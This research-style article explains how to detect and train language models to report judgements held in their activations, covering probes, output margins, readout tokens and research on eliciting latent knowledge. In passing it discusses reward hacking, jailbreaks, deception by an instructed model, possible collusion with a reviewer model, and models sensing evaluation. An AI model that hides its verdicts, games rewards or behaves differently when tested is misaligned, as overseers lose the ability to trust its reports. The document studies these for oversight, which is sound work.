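# Training language models to report the judgements held in their activations

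## How a model can hold a judgement that it does not state

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. In doing so, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who has the model's files can inspect. Activations can encode a verdict that the model's answer omits or contradicts, such as that an argument is invalid, that the answer just given is wrong, or that a reply exploited a flaw in the reward used in training. A *latent judgement* is a verdict about an input or an answer that an observer can recover from a model's activations, whether or not the model states it.

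One remedy is to train the model to state the judgement. Developers choose a *readout token*, which can be an existing word or a new vocabulary item. They train the model to output this token as its judgement and use the token's probability as a score.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 candidate conclusions, half valid and half with a single edit that broke the logic, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, but a simple classifier that read its activations ranked valid conclusions above broken ones almost perfectly.

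### One question, from tokens to answer

Suppose a user types "Is 91 a prime number? Answer YES or NO." 91 looks prime, but it is 7 × 13. A program called the tokeniser splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using that vector and the ones at earlier positions, so the vector at the last token can reflect the whole question. The vector at one layer and one position is called a *hidden state*. Nothing in it marks which numbers concern divisibility and which concern the request for a one-word answer.

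After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with a stored vector for each vocabulary item. Each comparison gives a score, the item's *logit*. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the model emits either the top-scoring token or a random draw weighted by probability. If only YES and NO are in play, one number decides the answer, the *output margin*:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = u · h

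Here h is the final hidden state and u is the stored vector for YES minus the one for NO. With logits of 14.2 and 13.1, the margin is 1.1, which gives YES about 75% of the probability that the two words share. A model that always emits the top-scoring word answers YES, and the user doesn't see the other 25%. As Villuri and colleagues point out, each step from hidden state to margin to word can lose information about the right answer but can never add any. Some trace of 7 × 13 may lie in h along a direction orthogonal to u, where it doesn't affect the margin. Or it may lower the margin from 3 to 1.1, in which case the answer is still YES.

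### Special tokens, adapters, probes and AUROC

The vocabulary also contains *special tokens*, which do not stand for words. One, for example, marks the end of the user's turn. Many models ship with spare special tokens, and developers can give one a meaning by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. An example might pair the question about 91 and the answer YES with a target token that means "wrong". Training then adjusts the model's weights until that token becomes likely in similar cases. Developers, not the model, insert a *trigger token* to start the report.

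Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, or leave those weights fixed and train an *adapter*. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 LoRA adapter adds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly.

A *linear probe* is a classifier trained on a model's hidden states, without changing the model. Researchers collect the hidden state h for each of, say, a thousand questions of the form "Is n prime?" and label it with the true answer. They then fit a weight vector θ and a constant b so that σ(θ · h + b) is near 1 for primes and near 0 for other numbers, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If h had only two entries, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, then θ · h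 + b would be 1.5 and the probe's output would be about 0.82.

Researchers mostly grade such scores by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two primes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-primes score 0.6 and 0.1. The prime scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Adding 10 to every score leaves the AUROC at 0.75, but a model that answers YES whenever the score is above 0.5 would now answer YES every time. So a model whose answers carry no information can still have scores that rank the cases well. In the experiment with 1,200 conclusions, the probe's AUROC was 0.96.

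### Extractable, used, reportable

A successful probe shows that an outside classifier can *extract* some information from the hidden states. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that models make mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, even though a single linear projection of a hidden layer recovers the sizes of such numbers to within about 2.3%. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) estimated county unemployment and company assets more accurately from hidden states than from the same models' written answers.

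How much of a model's judgement counts as hidden depends on the baseline. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) considers all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. External methods may use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods may also use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method beats every external method by a clear margin. Over about 1,700 factual questions and three models, the average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Other comparisons found smaller gains from hidden states. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them to a strong set of output signals raised AUROC by between 0.002 and 0.06. *Operational Proto-Introspection in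 Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in a model's reasoning, hidden states add little across questions once the baseline includes question difficulty, though they still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

A probe may also extract information that the model does not use. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a truth probe for a Gemma model instructed to deceive, and breaks the model's hidden states down into thousands of simpler features. Removing features on which both the probe and the model's True/False choice depended flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*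 (2026) reports a starker result in small models trained on bracket sequences, where a probe can read how deeply the brackets nest, but deleting what the probe reads has almost no effect on behaviour. Models can also use information that probes mostly fail to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. Swapping some of their middle-layer states changes the count, even though probes recover little about the count from those states.

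Information that a model can *report* is a further category. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for the word that means managing a country's international relations without input from others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. But it picked the correct word, "unilateralism", from a list of four, and produced it in all 20 attempts when told that it begins with *u*. When the researchers rejected its wrong answer and asked about its state, the model replied that it did not know the word. This example is unusually clear, and the controls do not fully rule out that the model searched for a word to fit the letter. Across the study, signals computed from the models distinguished failed from successful naming, but the models' stated confidence did so no better than chance.

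A readout token is meant to make extractable information reportable. Its output is a *faithful verdict* only if it depends on the internal state it is supposed to report and changes when that state changes. Testing this also takes an intervention. The term "latent judgement" is deliberately weaker than "belief" and requires only that the judgement be recoverable. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) would call an internal representation a belief only if it does well on accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects and use by the model.

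### Where the aim came from

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its name. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and picks a series whose footage looks good to people. Some footage looks good only because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must represent the tampering internally. The report therefore adds a second output, a "reporter", which shares the AI's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

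Two very different reporters do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" converts the AI's own picture of the situation into human terms, while the "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers except when the video misleads people, which is when the report matters. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

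Experiments on real language models followed within a year. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic asked models whether their own answers were true and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two options. The results were encouraging. They also trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a passage-completion task. Kadavath and colleagues warned that such an output might learn how hard a question is in general rather than what this model knows. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This is some evidence of self-knowledge,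 though the effect was small.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. They wrote out each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and fitted a probe to the hidden states so that the two probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, were consistent and confident. For each question the probe minimises

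[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. Probes trained this way averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed about the same. But other properties besides truth also flip between a statement and its negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the criticism that the method simply finds a prominent direction in the activations, which need not represent knowledge.

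### A token for the verdict

In early 2025 several people proposed giving the verdict its own token. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained models to produce a spare special token from their vocabulary when a reply was harmful or about to become so. For two of their three models, a probability above 0.001 for this token was enough to flag harm, even if the model did not emit it.

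Florian Dietz's proposal *Split Personality Training*, online by March 2025, targets the model's own misconduct. When the model finishes its answer, the system replaces the end-of-turn marker with a "personality-shift" token, and the model goes on to review the answer. Users never see this review, and it never feeds back into the conversation. Developers train the reviewing behaviour separately, on examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward instead of doing the task) and of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training). The personality-shift token is a trigger token, since the model can never generate it. In a simpler scheme, the model would add a "misalignment token" to its own bad replies. It would receive a reward of +1 for a good reply, 0 for a bad reply with the token and −1 for a bad reply without it. This gives the model some incentive to admit to a bad reply, but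 only where whoever assigns the reward can already recognise one.

These schemes and the earlier experiments target different judgements: whether a statement is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, whether a text is harmful, and whether the model itself has misbehaved. These need not be equally available in the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's own computation determines whether it refuses to answer or makes something up, so its hidden states must encode that decision. Correctness depends on the world as well as the answer, so a model need not represent it. In that study, using hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by about three percentage points at most. By the same reasoning, a model that picks an exploit over the intended solution should leave a clearer trace in its activations than one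 that makes an honest mistake.

Even if a probe can find the trace, training the model to report its judgement has advantages. The trained model needs no separate classifier at run time. Its report can also draw on more information, because a typical probe sees one hidden state, while a token that comes after the answer can use what the model has computed at every earlier position. And because the request is in words, developers can ask about something new by changing the words. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the proposal and puts the reviewer in a switchable adapter, also criticises probes for needing new training examples for each property and explaining nothing.

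One commenter on the original proposal preferred a separate reviewing model, which they thought would be strictly simpler, less likely to collude with the main model, and easy enough to connect to the main model's activations. Dietz replied that the separate model would always lag behind because it would have to relearn what the main model's activations mean each time training changed them.

Another commenter raised a problem that seems harder. The model learns to write the review by imitating texts from an overseer that never had access to the activations, so nothing in training pushes the model to consult them. It could become a good outside critic of its own answers, which would make it another human simulator. Dietz planned to train on cases where the set-up reveals what the model must have been doing, such as reward hacks for which the developers know the intended solution. That makes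 the labels more trustworthy, but the model may still learn to predict them from the text.

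## Checking that a judgement is there: direct questions, output margins and linear probes

Before developers train a readout token, they need to know that the model holds a judgement and that its ordinary output doesn't report it. Four checks can establish this without changing the model. The easiest is to ask the model directly. The second is to read the output margin, which requires access to the model's output probabilities. The third is to fit a threshold to the margin, which usually also requires some labelled cases. The fourth is to train a linear probe, which requires hidden states, more labels and considerable care. Each check is also the baseline for the next. For example, a probe that ranks cases no better than the margin reveals nothing that the margin doesn't already show.

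Villuri and colleagues ran all four on the same trials. The trials use 600 arguments, made by writing out 30 argument structures, each 8 to 16 steps long, in 20 subject areas. Each argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with a broken one, and the model must answer in one word. Most of the broken conclusions reverse a negation. A few are harder to spot, such as one that swaps the application and the module when the true conclusion has an application that builds and a module that counts as tested.

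### Asking the model

The model that always answered YES, a Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, also answered YES to 503 further broken conclusions that the researchers generated by fixed rules. Reversing the order of the options changed nothing. Negating the question, which reverses every correct answer, lowered accuracy to 38%. The model now answered NO 40 times, 32 of them on broken conclusions, for which NO had become the wrong answer. So its answers did depend slightly on whether a conclusion was broken, but in the wrong direction.

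A 4-billion-parameter model answered 93.2% of the questions correctly, but the 8-billion-parameter version answered only 84.8% correctly. The larger model scored lower because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and it got 93.7% of the rest right. With the output restricted to those two words, accuracy rose with size across three models, from 50.0% to 92.3% to 94.3%. A low score on direct questions may therefore mean only that some replies were hard to parse.

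One word also hides any doubt, and a request for a probability gets more out of a strong model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They put 16 questions to the model about each case. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating on a five-step scale, and 13 asked for a decision. The researchers then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the "inferred belief", lies behind all 16 responses. For a yes/no decision, their formula is

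log-odds(yes) = α + β · log-odds(z)

where α and β depend on the question and β is positive, so that a higher z always makes a yes more likely. If z predicts responses that played no part in estimating it, the model is behaving as if it held one belief about the case.

To see how much a single stated probability captures, they estimated z twice: once from that probability alone, and once from every response except the one they wanted to predict. They scored both estimates by c, a generalisation of AUROC to outcomes with more than two values, and took the ratio of the two scores' distance from chance:

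(c from the stated probability − 0.5) / (c from all other responses − 0.5)

With scores of 0.87 and 0.90, for example, the ratio would be 0.37/0.40, or 0.925. The ratio exceeded 0.9 for the best models. Weaker models did much worse, and they often acted only at a higher z when the same choice was framed as a bet.

The result shows that one well-chosen question to a capable model can replace fifteen others. But z comes only from outputs, so it can't reflect a judgement that never affects a response. The result therefore doesn't show what the activations would add.

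Smaller models give less usable numbers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) asked models of 3 to 8 billion parameters how confident they were in multi-step arithmetic. Their reports clustered at two values, and the error rate was about the same at both. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 models grade each of a large set of replies ten times. The most consistent models gave a reply their most common rating for it only 70–80% of the time, and some did so 40–50% of the time. The models also bunched their ratings near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama rated the better of two replies higher in 50.1% of pairs, and higher or equal in 92.6%. Much of this noise comes from sampling one token instead of using the whole distribution.

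### The output margin and one fitted threshold

Developers can compute the output margin, m = (u_yes − u_no) · h, without access to the hidden state h, because m also equals the logarithm of the probability of YES divided by the probability of NO. In practice a vocabulary holds several versions of each word, with and without capitals or a leading space. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, therefore add up the probability q of every version:

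p(YES) = Σ q(yes-tokens) / [Σ q(yes-tokens) + Σ q(no-tokens)]

With one token on each side this is just σ(m), so it ranks cases exactly as the margin does.

The 0.6B model's margins were usually higher for valid conclusions than for broken ones (AUROC 0.887), but all 1,200 were positive, meaning that YES scored above NO even on the broken conclusions. The threshold offset, the distance of the mean margin from zero, was 4.6 standard deviations. If the margins were normally distributed, about two in a million would be negative.

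The fix is to answer YES only when m exceeds a threshold τ. Villuri and colleagues fitted τ on 29 of the 30 argument structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. With τ at about 2.93, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting τ to the median margin worked equally well and needs no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid. Estimating the offset from content-free placeholder text gave just 55.9%, so the estimate has to come from real questions. It also has to come from questions with the same wording, because a threshold carried over to another phrasing gave 77–83% where the two offsets were similar, but 63–75% where they differed by two standard deviations.

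Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They moved the offset from +4.64 to +0.01 and accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The order of the individual trials changed somewhat (rank correlation 0.79), but most of the improvement came from the shift in the threshold. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margin could achieve, which suggests that the reasoning added computation.

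Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, seem to contradict this. They found no benefit from giving a version of GPT-4o up to 32 labelled examples, and more examples tended to worsen detection of harassment and violence. But they measured AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, so examples that only recentred the margins would not have improved it.

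Villuri and colleagues tested how general the threshold problem is by varying the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models from three families, which gave 120 combinations. In the 90 that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance regardless of the model's ability. The margin's ranking varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. In the other 30 combinations, the answers were arbitrary letters, such as B for "supported" and A for the opposite. Here the margins of the larger models sometimes flipped, and the 4B model had an AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering, which is an almost perfect ranking in reverse. Reversing the margin's sign or going back to ordinary words would fix this, but changing the threshold would not.

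The offset does not seem to come from the later training that makes models agreeable to users. The 0.6B model already had an offset of +2.6 before that training, while the 4B model was well centred.

At 8B, reading the margin with a fitted threshold scored 94.2%, against 84.8% for free-form replies. The threshold contributed little to this gain, since a forced choice without a fitted threshold scored 94.3%. The gain came from scoring the two words directly, so replies containing neither word were no longer a problem.

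Fine-tuning a readout token on a balanced set of YES and NO labels will almost certainly recentre the margins. A token that raised the 0.6B model from 50% to 81% would have done no better than one fitted number, so the fair comparison is with the repaired margin.

### Training a linear probe

Developers can use a probe to look for a verdict in directions that don't affect the margin and at layers that don't feed directly into the output. They first have to choose the labels, which determine what the probe learns to detect. Goel and colleagues silently corrupted one step in chains of arithmetic and trained probes to tell corrupted contexts from clean ones. The probes exceeded 0.98 AUROC in all five set-ups, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the corruption would lead to a wrong final answer. "There is an error above" and "my answer will be wrong" are separate judgements,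 and a developer who wants to detect the second has to train a probe on labels for it.

Labels also need to be accurate. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of marking answers to factual questions as right or wrong. Labels from a language model that judged the meaning of the answer gave better probes than labels based on shared words. About 128 to 256 labelled examples were often enough to train a useful probe when training and test questions came from the same source.

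The next choice is which token the probe reads. A probe that classifies an input usually reads the last token of the prompt, while one that classifies an answer can read the answer token. Villuri and colleagues used the answer token for the 0.6B model and the last input token for the larger ones. Averaging over all tokens has had mixed results. It substantially hurt performance for Tillman and Mossing, but Goel and colleagues got their best result, 0.997, from an average.

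The middle to late layers are a sensible place to start probing. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about 75% of the way through the network. In the 0.6B model, probes scored at most 0.60 up to layer 4, then improved through the middle layers and levelled off at 0.95–0.96 by layer 16. We would expect this gradual rise if the model works out the verdict over successive layers. If every layer is tried and only the best test score is reported, that score will partly reflect luck. Choosing the layer by a second round of cross-validation inside the training data guards against this. For Villuri and colleagues, this method selected layer 18 for all 30 training sets and changed the result by no more than 0.001.

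Probing at layer 0 is a quick check for mistakes. Before the first layer, the vector at the last token depends only on that token. If every prompt ends in the same token, a probe on that vector must score exactly 0.5, and anything higher means the label has leaked in. Goel and colleagues passed this test, but most of their signal appeared just one layer later. That early jump is at least as consistent with the probe picking up surface cues, such as an odd-looking number, as with it reading a worked-out judgement.

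The probe's weights then come from minimising

Σᵢ [−yᵢ log pᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖θ‖², with pᵢ = σ(θ · hᵢ + b)

The sum penalises confident mistakes, with yᵢ = 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. This matters because with 1,000 examples and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. For instance, in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) searched over λ, the layer and the last few token positions together.

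More complex probes are seldom worth the extra effort. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), with 600 training examples per domain, logistic regression gave better-calibrated probabilities than small neural networks, which overfitted. Srey and colleagues found that larger probes helped mainly when the input features were weak and generally did worse on new datasets.

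The most important choice is which data to hold out. A random split would have put the same argument structure in both the training and test sets, in different subject areas, and the probe could have learned the quirks of each structure. Villuri and colleagues therefore held out one whole structure at a time, as they had done for the threshold. They also computed error bars by resampling whole structures, since the 40 trials within a structure resemble each other. Goel and colleagues also held out kinds of error, training on four and testing on the fifth.

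After all this the 0.6B model's probe scored 0.964, with a 95% interval from 0.950 to 0.976. It got 89.8% of verdicts right on the trials where the model itself had scored 50%, and no held-out structure fell below 0.90. The larger models left far less for a probe to add:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
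| Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

A little does remain. On the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, its probe gave the correct verdict 63% of the time.

### How much the text gives away

The probe's score of 0.964 alone does not show that the model checked the logic, because the broken conclusions might just look odd. Two other methods scored well below the probe. A simple measure of word overlap between premises and conclusion reached 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder reached 0.642.

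A tougher control trains the probe on the same model's states when it reads the conclusion without the premises. The probe still scored 0.817, even though the model had no premises to check the conclusion against. With premises from another argument, it scored 0.828. Much of the signal must therefore come from how plausible the conclusion sounds. The share depends on the type of edit. For reversed negations, the probe scored 0.933 from the conclusion alone. For edits that kept the same words but swapped who did what to whom, it scored only 0.592 from the conclusion alone, compared with 0.915 when the premises were present. Those swaps are the best evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

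Villuri and colleagues then built a task in which an answer's plausibility gives no clue to whether it is true. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the candidate answer gives its final position. Each false position is the true endpoint of some other path with the same number of steps, so true and false positions have identical distributions. A probe given only the candidate answer scored exactly 0.500.

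The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of two or three steps, its margin scored 0.587 and its probe 0.704, so it had apparently worked out part of the answer but its output reflected only some of that. On paths of four to six steps, the scores were 0.538 and 0.581, and the probe found almost nothing despite being trained on 1,600 trials. This is reassuring about the method, because a method that always found hidden knowledge couldn't show whether any was there.

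The result was different when the models wrote the conclusions themselves. A classifier trained only on ten surface features of each written answer, covering its length, format and completeness, did better than the hidden-state probe. With rough labels based on keywords, the classifier scored 0.870 on held-out structures and the probe 0.856. With stricter labels from two strong language models, the classifier scored 0.947 and the 4B model's probe 0.818, and combining the two gave no improvement. The surface features worked well because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see in the text. The rough labels also confused the comparison, because they partly measured surface properties that the hidden states also encode.

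The hidden states may still contain a judgement, but such an experiment cannot reveal it. The result is awkward for readout tokens, because many of them are meant to judge answers the model wrote itself.

A probe applied before the answer begins can't rely on surface features of the answer, but it can still rely on those of the question. In the same study, a difficulty baseline with four features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every pre-answer probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues had more success on mathematics. Their probes predicted whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model would solve a problem with an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.64 for a classifier that used only the weighted word counts of the question. The advantage was less consistent on programming problems, and for one reasoning model the word-count classifier did slightly better than the probe (0.83 against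 0.81). The signal also weakened when models reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, perhaps because much of what determines success then happens after the point where the probe is applied.

### Telling the model what to judge

An ordinary probe reads whatever the model computed while processing a text. In *prompted probing*, developers tell the model what to judge before reading its hidden state. Tillman and Mossing followed each passage with an instruction such as "Does the passage contain violence?", asked for Yes or No, and trained the probe on the last token before the reply. They suggest that the question makes the model gather relevant information from across the passage into that position. This method is the closest in this section to a readout token, which also comes after the material being judged.

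Tillman and Mossing's tests covered harassment, violence, film reviews and the correctness of GPT-4o's own answers to hard factual questions. Prompted probes needed the fewest labels and beat unprompted ones, most clearly when labels were scarce. The difference between the Yes and No logits was a strong baseline that needed no labels, but every kind of probe could overtake it with enough training data, by the widest margin on the factual questions. Combining the logit difference with the prompted probe did not substantially improve on the better of the two. They therefore recommend asking the model when labels are scarce, and prompted probing when labels are plentiful and the extra computation is acceptable. Their comparison did not include fine-tuning, but they report anecdotally that a much smaller fine-tuned model matched or slightly beat their best methods on the two moderation tasks.

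*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested whether the model needs to be told exactly what to look for. It used probes for malicious requests on three models, always holding out an entire dataset, and compared several prompt endings. One asked the model to classify the request as malicious or benign, and another asked it to use the classes "A" and "B" without any explanation. Others told it to read carefully or stated an irrelevant fact about the ocean.

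For Llama, ending the prompt with a request to classify the text as malicious or benign raised AUROC by 3.8 points over no ending, and a request to classify it as a meaningless A or B raised it by 3.6. An instruction to read carefully and a fact about the ocean had no effect. Gemma gained similarly from both classification endings, although irrelevant text also helped it slightly, and Qwen's AUROC was already too high to rise much. Most of the gain therefore came from the request to classify, and naming the real classes helped further only at very strict thresholds. The endings mainly improve how the probe ranks inputs, so a prompted probe still needs a threshold fitted to its own scores.

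When researchers build the direction from contrasting prompts, the exact wording can matter a lot. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined attempts to measure whether models can tell that someone is testing them. These attempts subtract the average hidden state on prompts that look like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test, then score how well the resulting direction separates new cases. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs. On the same four models, one pair gave a correlation of +0.94 between the score and model size, and another gave −0.82. Directions computed from the same pair on different halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

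Probes trained on labelled cases have less freedom of this kind, because the labels specify what they must separate. Still, a judgement that shows up under only one phrasing is weak grounds for training a token. It takes little effort to try several phrasings and to test a control direction that carries no information about the judgement. In Noël's data, such a control reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

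### Three diagnoses and their remedies

If the model's answers in a forced choice carry no information about the truth, the fault must lie in the threshold, in the direction u_yes − u_no, or earlier, because the answer depends on the final hidden state only through the margin m. The margin and a linear probe together can distinguish these faults. If the margin ranks cases well, some threshold would give useful answers, and the model is merely *miscalibrated*. If the margin ranks cases at chance, moving the threshold will not help. If a probe still ranks them well, the model has computed the verdict but the output direction does not pick it up, and the judgement is *concealed*. If the probe fails too, the judgement is *absent*, at least in any form a linear probe can find.

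| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Fit a threshold or add worked examples |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Use the probe, or train a readout |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Allow more reasoning or use a stronger model |

Only the concealed case needs a trained readout in the strict sense. If the judgement is absent, training may still raise the score, but only because the model has learned a new skill or learned to guess from the text. Its token then doesn't report a judgement that existed before training.

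Real cases can be mixtures. Villuri and colleagues measured how far apart valid and broken conclusions lie along each direction, in standard deviations, a quantity known as d′. Along the 0.6B model's output direction d′ was 1.72, and along the probe's direction it was 2.28. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) and best accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d′ = 1.72 these formulas give 0.89 and about 81%, almost exactly what the margin and the fitted threshold achieved. The one-number repair had thus got everything out of the output direction that was there to get. What remained, the step from 81.0% to the probe's 89.8%, is the concealed part. By 4B the two directions separated the groups equally well, with a d′ of 3.74 each, and the probe's lead in AUROC had shrunk to 0.010.

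On this evidence, most "hidden knowledge" is due to a badly placed threshold. It is uncertain how far this applies to other judgements. The experiments used synthetic problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and Gekhman and colleagues found a much larger gap between internal and external scores on factual questions. The experiments also didn't include questions about a model's own misconduct, where training might well remove the verdict from the answer.

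### Models used as graders

Many systems already use language models to grade other models' answers, which allows a test on more natural material. Girrbach and colleagues compared ordinary ratings from 1 to 10 with three scores that don't depend on random sampling. The first is the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities, Σ n · p(n). The second is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the reply is good. The third comes from a probe trained at the position where the rating would appear. They measured how often each method gave the better of two replies a higher score, averaged over ten benchmarks.

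For Qwen3 14B, the probe and the plain probability of "yes" both reached 78%, against 64% for the weighted rating. Changing the question therefore recovered as much as access to the activations did, so the probe's lead over the weighted rating need not indicate a concealed judgement. For Phi-4, the weighted rating and the better of two probes tied at 80%. Probes were clearly better only for Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for grading. Its replies did not follow the required format, which made both probability scores useless, but its probe reached 73%. Probes did worse at matching the exact ratings that people or GPT-4 had given. For Phi-4, their correlation with those ratings was about 0.47, against 0.59 for the weighted rating, possibly because training on good/bad labels pushes a probe's scores towards the extremes.

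Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, report a stronger advantage. They show the model two texts and complete the verdict for it both ways, once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". From each of the two final hidden states, φ⁺ and φ⁻, they subtract the average for that ending, which removes the effect of the words "1" and "2" themselves. The probe then works on the difference:

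P(first choice is better) = σ(w · [(φ⁺ − μ⁺) − (φ⁻ − μ⁻)])

Everything the two prompts share cancels out, and what remains should mostly reflect which completion fits the model's own judgement. The researchers fit w by logistic regression when they have labels, and otherwise use the direction along which the differences vary most.

On six datasets that covered text quality and common sense, the label-free probes agreed with human judgements better than prompting did for every model except the smallest, a Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters. A misplaced threshold is unlikely to explain this, because the prompting baseline averaged over both orders of the two texts, which cancels any constant preference for the first position. Probes trained with labels did better still. For the Gemma 2 family, they beat LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same number of examples, especially on subjective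 qualities such as coherence. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to do better once labels are abundant. When labels are scarce, a trained readout may well do worse than the probe it is supposed to replace.

Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with the strongest simple baseline, the grader's own p(YES). Three models solved mathematics problems from two collections, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and then judged their own solutions. The probe was a small neural network that read 32 attention heads (components that move information between positions), which the researchers selected using only training data. Its AUROC was higher than that of p(YES) in five of the six combinations of model and collection, by 0.03 to 0.17. The exception was Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, where p(YES) scored 0.873 and the probe 0.858, a difference within the margin of error.

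AUROC can miss what matters in practice, though. Imagine that people have time to review only the lowest-scoring answers. Gulati and Wunder prove that the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible amount of review from none to all, equals

π/2 + (1 − π) · AUROC

where π is the proportion of wrong answers. AUROC thus gives as much weight to reviewing 80% of answers as to reviewing 5%. At 5% the probe caught more errors in all six combinations, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. Even for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K it caught 40% of the errors, against 31% for p(YES). A readout token meant to flag rare failures needs the same kind of test, at the number of alarms that its users can handle.

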